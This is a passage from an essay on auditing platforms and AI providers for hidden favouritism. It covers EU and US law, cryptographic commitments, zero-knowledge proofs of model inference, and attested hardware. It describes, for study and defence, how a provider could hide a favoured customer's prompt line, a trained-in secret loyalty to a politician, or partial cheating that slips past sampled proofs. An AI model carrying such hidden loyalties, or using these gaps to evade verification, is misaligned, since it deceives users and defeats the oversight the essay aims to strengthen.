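The Commission itself doesn't need a research purpose. It can use its powers under Articles 69 and 72 before opening formal proceedings, and can fine a company up to 1% of annual turnover for giving misleading answers or refusing an inspection. Meta could leave some of the Oversight Board's questions about cross-check unanswered without risking a fine.

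In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to keep internal documents about changes to its recommendation algorithms for the rest of the year. It also asked for access to interfaces that would help it examine how widely accounts' posts spread. An order like this is well suited to finding a hidden boost because it preserves the change history before anyone can alter or delete it. But the public learns of the findings only if the Commission publishes them.

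### Privileges that the law requires

Some laws require platforms to treat certain users differently. Under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, in force since August 2025, a news organisation can declare to a very large platform that it is editorially independent and subject to recognised journalistic standards. If the platform accepts the declaration, then before restricting the organisation under its terms of service, it must normally explain why and allow 24 hours for a reply. There are exceptions for illegal content and measures against systemic risks, among other things.

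As under cross-check, a post stays up longer because of who published it. But the law makes the privilege public, sets out who qualifies and limits the delay to a day, far less than the delays the Oversight Board found under cross-check. Platforms must also report each year on the restrictions they impose on these organisations, and Meta includes such a report in its *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports*. The main risk is that a platform accepts a propaganda outlet's false claim to be independent.

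Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 takes a similar approach for services that the regulator, Ofcom, places in its top category. Before such a service removes a recognised news publisher's content, it must usually notify the publisher, give reasons and consider its reply. The Act also requires these services to apply their terms consistently. The two duties are compatible as long as the test for consistency compares recognised publishers and ordinary users only with others in the same group.

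A platform needs a list of news organisations to comply with either law, so finding a list doesn't prove there is a hidden exception. The auditor has to check whether everyone on it meets the legal definition and whether the list switches off anything beyond what the law requires.

### Consistency laws in the United States

Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that regulate platforms' decisions more directly. Florida required large platforms to apply their standards for bans, removals and reduced visibility "in a consistent manner" among users. But the law also created new privileged users by forbidding platforms to ban political candidates, with fines of up to $250,000 a day, and by giving special protection to large journalistic organisations.

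Texas prohibited large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint they express. This ban doesn't cover most privileged-user exceptions, because a platform that let big advertisers break its spam rules, whatever their politics, would not be discriminating by viewpoint. Texas also required notices, appeals and regular transparency reports, and Meta lists a report under that part of the law.

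NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, challenged both laws. In 2022, one federal appeals court found that Florida's consistency rule was probably unconstitutional, while another upheld the Texas law. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both judgments because neither court had properly considered the laws' full scope. The majority added that the First Amendment protects selecting and ordering posts for a feed like Facebook's as expressive activity, and that a state may not interfere merely to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. The appeals courts then returned the cases to the trial courts to establish the facts.

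Opponents of consistency laws argue on free-speech grounds that deciding which speakers to favour is part of editing. A newspaper may print a senator's letter and reject a reader's similar one. A court that enforces consistency also has to judge the content of two posts to decide whether they are alike. The EU's Digital Services Act raises similar concerns. The US government has attacked it as a tool of censorship and denounced the fine against X, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*.

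Supporters of disclosure can reply that a platform may still favour anyone it likes if it says so. That is a good defence of access to records and of laws against deception, such as the one behind the New Mexico verdict. It is weaker for Florida's rule and Article 14(4), which also restrict what a platform may do even when it is honest about it.

Access to records also creates dangers. A list of threatened dissidents would help the government that threatens them. Auditors can reduce this danger by working with coded account names, since they need to know each account's category and treatment but rarely its owner. An official who can demand enforcement logs can also pressure a company to treat the ruling party leniently, which is a reason to give access to independent auditors and researchers as well as to governments.

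### What the AI Act reaches

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code, and appoint independent experts to help. It can also require changes, restrict a model's availability, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

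These powers exist to enforce the duties in the Act, which don't include treating all users alike. Providers must document their models, follow copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Those risks would plausibly include a secret loyalty that could help a politician seize power, or an account for which the company had switched off safeguards against biological weapons, but they would not include giving an investor's friend fuller answers.

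The Act also distinguishes a model from the system built around it. If a company's software adds an instruction to one customer's system prompt, that instruction is not in the model's weights, so the Commission could evaluate the model thoroughly and still miss it. If the Commission tested the system through its own account, it would see only how the company treats the Commission. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, has some authority over systems whose provider also made the underlying model, but it would still have to show that the favouritism breached a legal duty. A company that falsely advertised equal service would be more exposed under consumer law.

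### Employees and outside testers

Employees are best placed to tell an auditor what to ask for. Frances Haugen took her documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, whose whistleblower rules protect people who report that a company has misled investors. Such laws cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but favours for a customer would rarely count as such a risk. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it does not cover an exception that breaches no duty in the Act. The European Commission also has a whistleblower tool for the Digital Services Act, according to BABL AI's *EU Commission Identifies Preliminary Breaches of Digital Services Act by X*.

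Outside testers have weaker protection. Most platforms forbid fake accounts and automated data collection, both of which a paired test may need. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington held that researchers who wanted to test job sites for discrimination would not commit a crime under the main federal hacking law by creating fictitious profiles in breach of the sites' terms. But a platform can still close a tester's accounts, as Facebook did in 2021 to New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. Article 40 doesn't solve this problem, because it gives researchers a right to data but not to open test accounts and post from them.

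## Proving uniform treatment without opening the system

An operator could prove that it applied the same rule to everyone without showing outsiders its code, lists or logs. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) explains how. The goal is procedural regularity, meaning that an operator announces a set of rules and applies them consistently. This differs slightly from the identity-swap criterion, because an operator could consistently apply a rule that favours celebrities. The paper acknowledges that procedural regularity doesn't guarantee good policy.

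Kroll and colleagues' main example is a lottery in which the US State Department awards 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspect the government of fixing the draw for people it favours. Publishing the software wouldn't show whether the department had used it, and publishing the applications would violate the applicants' privacy. Kroll and colleagues propose that the department publish sealed versions of both, then prove that the sealed software and applications produce the announced winners.

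### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The operator feeds a file and a random key into a mathematical function and publishes the short string that comes out. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and the operator can't find a different file that produces the same string. To open the commitment, the operator reveals the file and the key, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that it produces the published string. Without the random key, someone who knew that the file held a number from 1 to 100 could identify it by trying all 100.

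A commitment alone leaves the operator free to lose the key or refuse to reveal it. An overseer would then know that something was wrong, but not what. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem by establishing a fact about the contents while the envelope stays closed. The Kroll design combines the two:

1. Before any cases arise, the operator publishes a commitment A to its rule.
2. For each case, it logs a commitment B to the inputs and a commitment C to the decision.
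3. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof that applying the rule in A to the inputs in B gives the decision in C.
4. Anyone can check the proofs, and check that every entry refers to the same A.
5. If someone challenges a decision, a court can order the operator to open the commitments.

### A toy moderation rule

Suppose a platform gives each post a score from 0 to 100 and removes it if the score reaches a threshold. The form of the rule is public, but the threshold, 80, is secret. For simplicity, the decisions are also public.

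| Post | Author (secret) | Score (secret) | Decision (public) | Proof (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary user | 91 | Remove | Valid |
| 2 | Film star | 91 | Remove | Valid |
| 3 | Ordinary user | 42 | Keep | Valid |
| 4 | Film star | 91 | Keep | Impossible to produce |

To justify a removal, the platform has to prove that the score minus the threshold isn't negative. Some commitments allow arithmetic, so a verifier can combine the sealed score and the sealed threshold into a sealed difference. For post 1, the difference is 11, or 0001011 in binary. The platform commits to each of the seven digits, then proves that each is a 0 or a 1 and that together they make up the difference. Seven binary digits can only represent numbers from 0 to 127, so the difference can't be negative. The verifier learns only that the difference is within that range.

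To justify keeping a post, the platform does the same for the threshold minus the score minus 1. This is 37 for post 3 but −12 for post 4. Seven digits can't represent −12, so the platform can't log the film star's exemption with a valid proof.

The verifier doesn't need to know who wrote the posts, because the public form of the rule doesn't take the author as an input. If the whole rule were secret, the proofs would show only that the platform had used the same rule each time. For such cases, Kroll and colleagues suggest an additional proof, for example that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. A platform could likewise compute each decision twice, once with the real author and once with another, and prove that the results match.

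The example doesn't explain where the score comes from. A dishonest platform could simply enter 42 for the film star's post. To prevent this, B has to contain the post itself, and the proof has to cover the model that scores it. That is far more computation than comparing two numbers, because a large model performs billions of operations on every word.

### Ranking systems

Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, proposed a proof of this kind for Twitter in April 2023, just after the company published its ranking code without the trained models. According to Fortune (2023), Kang offered to show how outsiders could verify the algorithm while the models' weights stayed hidden. In September, Kang wrote that verifying Twitter's model took six hours, and introduced a faster system called TensorPlonk. A feed changes whenever someone opens the app, so a six-hour proof would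 be useful only for occasional checks. The proof would also have to cover the final order of the posts, because Twitter could otherwise prove that it had computed each score correctly and then multiply the scores of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000.

Proofs are more practical for small systems. According to the software company Giza, the news site Rekt News can prove that each recommendation comes from its published algorithm, and readers can check the proof in their browsers. Since the algorithm is public, readers can also see whether it favours an author.

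### Proofs for language models

Proofs for language models have become much faster. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described zero-knowledge verification as thousands of times slower than running the model. In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype. The provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

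The table compares FlashProve with three other systems. The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the rest come from Solberg (2026) in *Sable*.

| System | Model | Proving speed | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds on an ordinary processor | Not given |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 183 kB |
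| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one graphics processor | 135 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | About 111 tokens a second on one graphics processor | 18.8 MB |

These systems prove different things. FlashProve hides the model's weights, but by default each proof checks only one token. It also can't detect when a provider cuts a reply short, so a company could give favoured customers full answers and everyone else only the first half. Sable covers the whole reply, including the rule for when to stop, at a cost of about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. But its proofs leak information, and about 19,000 of them would be enough to reconstruct the model. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

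Sable also requires the provider to serve a version of the model that calculates entirely in whole numbers. This version's most likely next word differs from the original's about 14% of the time, although its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, falls only from 83.2% to 81.8%.

Sable can expose a line that a chatbot company added to one customer's system prompt. The user's software checks the proof against the complete text the model received, so a proof that includes a hidden line fails. But commercial chatbots normally have hidden instructions for every user.

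*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing words into the same commitment as the weights. Two customers could then compare their commitments without seeing the prompts. If the commitments match, the company can't have swapped in a different prompt for one of them. But it could still have committed to a rule that adds a line to the prompt for certain accounts.

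To save time, FlashProve-Next checks random samples of the computation. By default, it is designed to catch a provider that does at least half of the work wrong. The chance that all 105 samples miss this is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Even if the provider makes 2⁶⁴ attempts to find a proof that passes, its chance of success is about 1 in 2⁴¹. But a provider that corrupts slightly less than half of the work can pass every time. Lowering the threshold from half to 10% requires 691 samples and about 6.6 times as much computation per proof. The system is also far from commercial scale, since one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds.

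### Hardware that attests to its software

Secure hardware provides a faster but weaker guarantee. The processor runs a program in an isolated area that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. It computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the program and signs it with a secret key the manufacturer built into the chip. A user checks the signature, then compares the hash with that of a program auditors have examined. The program runs much faster than it would with a zero-knowledge proof because the chip doesn't have to prove each calculation.

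The user has to trust the chip instead of the operator. As Song points out, this means trusting the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and trusting that nobody can extract secrets by measuring the chip's behaviour. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia's declared protection for its H100 processor excludes sophisticated physical attacks. That gap is serious when the operator is the suspect, because the operator may have the machines in its own building.

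The hash also has to cover everything that affects the outcome. If the program loads a whitelist from a database each morning, the operator can add a name without changing the program's hash. The chip would have to include the whitelist and all the settings in what it signs.

### Where an exception could still hide

Proofs and attestations cover only the steps that the operator includes in them. Grace Kind distinguishes the integrity of a model from the integrity of its inputs and outputs. A platform could run the right model but give it a harmless sentence instead of the film star's post, or ignore the result.

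Adding a public log would let everyone see the same entries and the same commitment to the rule, so the operator couldn't show different rules to different people. The operator could give users signed receipts promising that a particular post or report will appear in the log. It could also publish a hash of its exception list, computed with a random key so that people can't test guesses about what's on it.

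| Where the exception is | Public log | User receipts | Published hash of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whitelist before the proven step | Helps if every post needs an entry | Help if someone reported the post | Helps only if the operator admits the list exists |
| A whitelist after the proven step | Helps if entries identify the post | Help the person who reported it find the entry | Helps only if the operator admits the list exists |
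| A decision missing from the log | Doesn't help by itself | Help if someone holds a receipt | Doesn't help |
| Identity inferred from other inputs | Doesn't help | Don't help | Doesn't help |
| An exception in the committed rule | Shows only that the rule stayed the same | Don't help | Shows when the list changes |

#### The completeness problem

An operator can supply valid proofs for a million logged decisions and still hide another by leaving it out of the log. Kroll and colleagues note a similar problem in the US visa lottery, where it is harder to prove that the draw included exactly the people who applied than to prove that it followed the rules. The State Department could add fake applications and give any winning places to people it favoured. On a social network, the main danger is that the operator never logs favoured users' posts.

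Receipts let people check for omissions. The operator can arrange the log as a tree of hashes, where each hash combines the two below it and the top hash represents the entire log. Someone with a receipt can confirm that an entry is in a log of a million by checking about 20 hashes. A receipt is only a statement by the operator, but it becomes evidence against the operator if the promised entry is missing.

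If the platform's own software flagged the post, perhaps nobody has a receipt for it. But an exempted post normally stays visible, so outsiders could still check it if the platform had to log a decision for every post, including those it keeps. Anyone could choose a film star's post and ask for its log entry, along with proof that the entry refers to that post. The platform would then have to admit that the entry is missing or prove that the post scored below 80.

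This would require many more proofs. If a post has 40 tokens, Sable's 6.4 cents would cover about 100 posts, so proofs for 100 million posts would cost roughly $64,000, assuming the cost depends only on the amount of text. Images and videos would cost more.

Random checks would be cheaper. The platform could commit to all of its decisions and then prove a random 1% of them for about $640. If a film star had received 300 improper exemptions, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one. To stop the platform from predicting or influencing the selection, Kroll and colleagues recommend combining random numbers from several sources.

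The log also needs reliable times. Much of the benefit of Meta's cross-check program came from delayed enforcement, and a proof that the platform correctly removed a post is equally valid whether the removal took five minutes or five days. If the platform publishes a new top hash every hour, it can't backdate entries, and a receipt could include a deadline for the decision.

An exception made after the proven step is easier to spot. If the log records a decision to remove a post that is still online, the platform hasn't carried out that decision. But outsiders can't detect a hidden boost to a post's ranking this way unless the proof covers the feed users see.

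#### Identity in other inputs

A system can use follower counts instead of a list of names to identify privileged users, and a large model may also recognise a singer from a face in a photograph or a name in the text. Publishing the list of inputs would reveal that the system uses follower counts, but not what the model infers from a photograph.

The platform could prove that a decision stays the same when the follower count changes. For less obvious clues to a user's status, an auditor would have to test the model with many matched posts. Commitments make this test more reliable because they let the platform prove that the tested model is the one it uses for everyone. Volkswagen's regulators had no proof that the software settings they tested were the ones the cars used on the road.

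#### An exception inside the rule

Suppose a platform commits to a rule that removes posts scoring at least 80 unless the author is on a list. It can then exempt a film star on that list and give a valid zero-knowledge proof that it followed the rule, without revealing why the post stayed up. Requiring the platform to prove that each decision would be the same for another author would expose the exception, because it couldn't produce that proof for the film star's post.

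Some exceptions are lawful, such as those for recognised news organisations. The platform could publish a hash of the list of these exceptions and prove that every entry has a certificate from an approved body, without revealing any names. It could also prove how long the list is, which would have avoided much of the confusion over the size of Meta's list. The hash can't show whether a person deserves to be on the list, but auditors with legal access to the records could open the list and check whether the certificates were justified.

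An exception can also be trained into a model's weights. A company that has trained its model to favour a politician can still prove that every user got the same model, so that proof doesn't rule out favouritism. Proofs about training could help. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for outsiders to verify audits of a model while its weights and training data stay secret, although the provider has to reveal the model's architecture. The paper gives the example of a copyright holder who wants to know whether a company trained on their work. An auditor might similarly check whether the data contains conversations that praise a particular investor.

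*zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies proofs about training to language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Proving a 512-token test took 16 to 131 seconds. Committing to the weights took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model. These times are manageable at this size, but an auditor still has to guess whom the data might favour.
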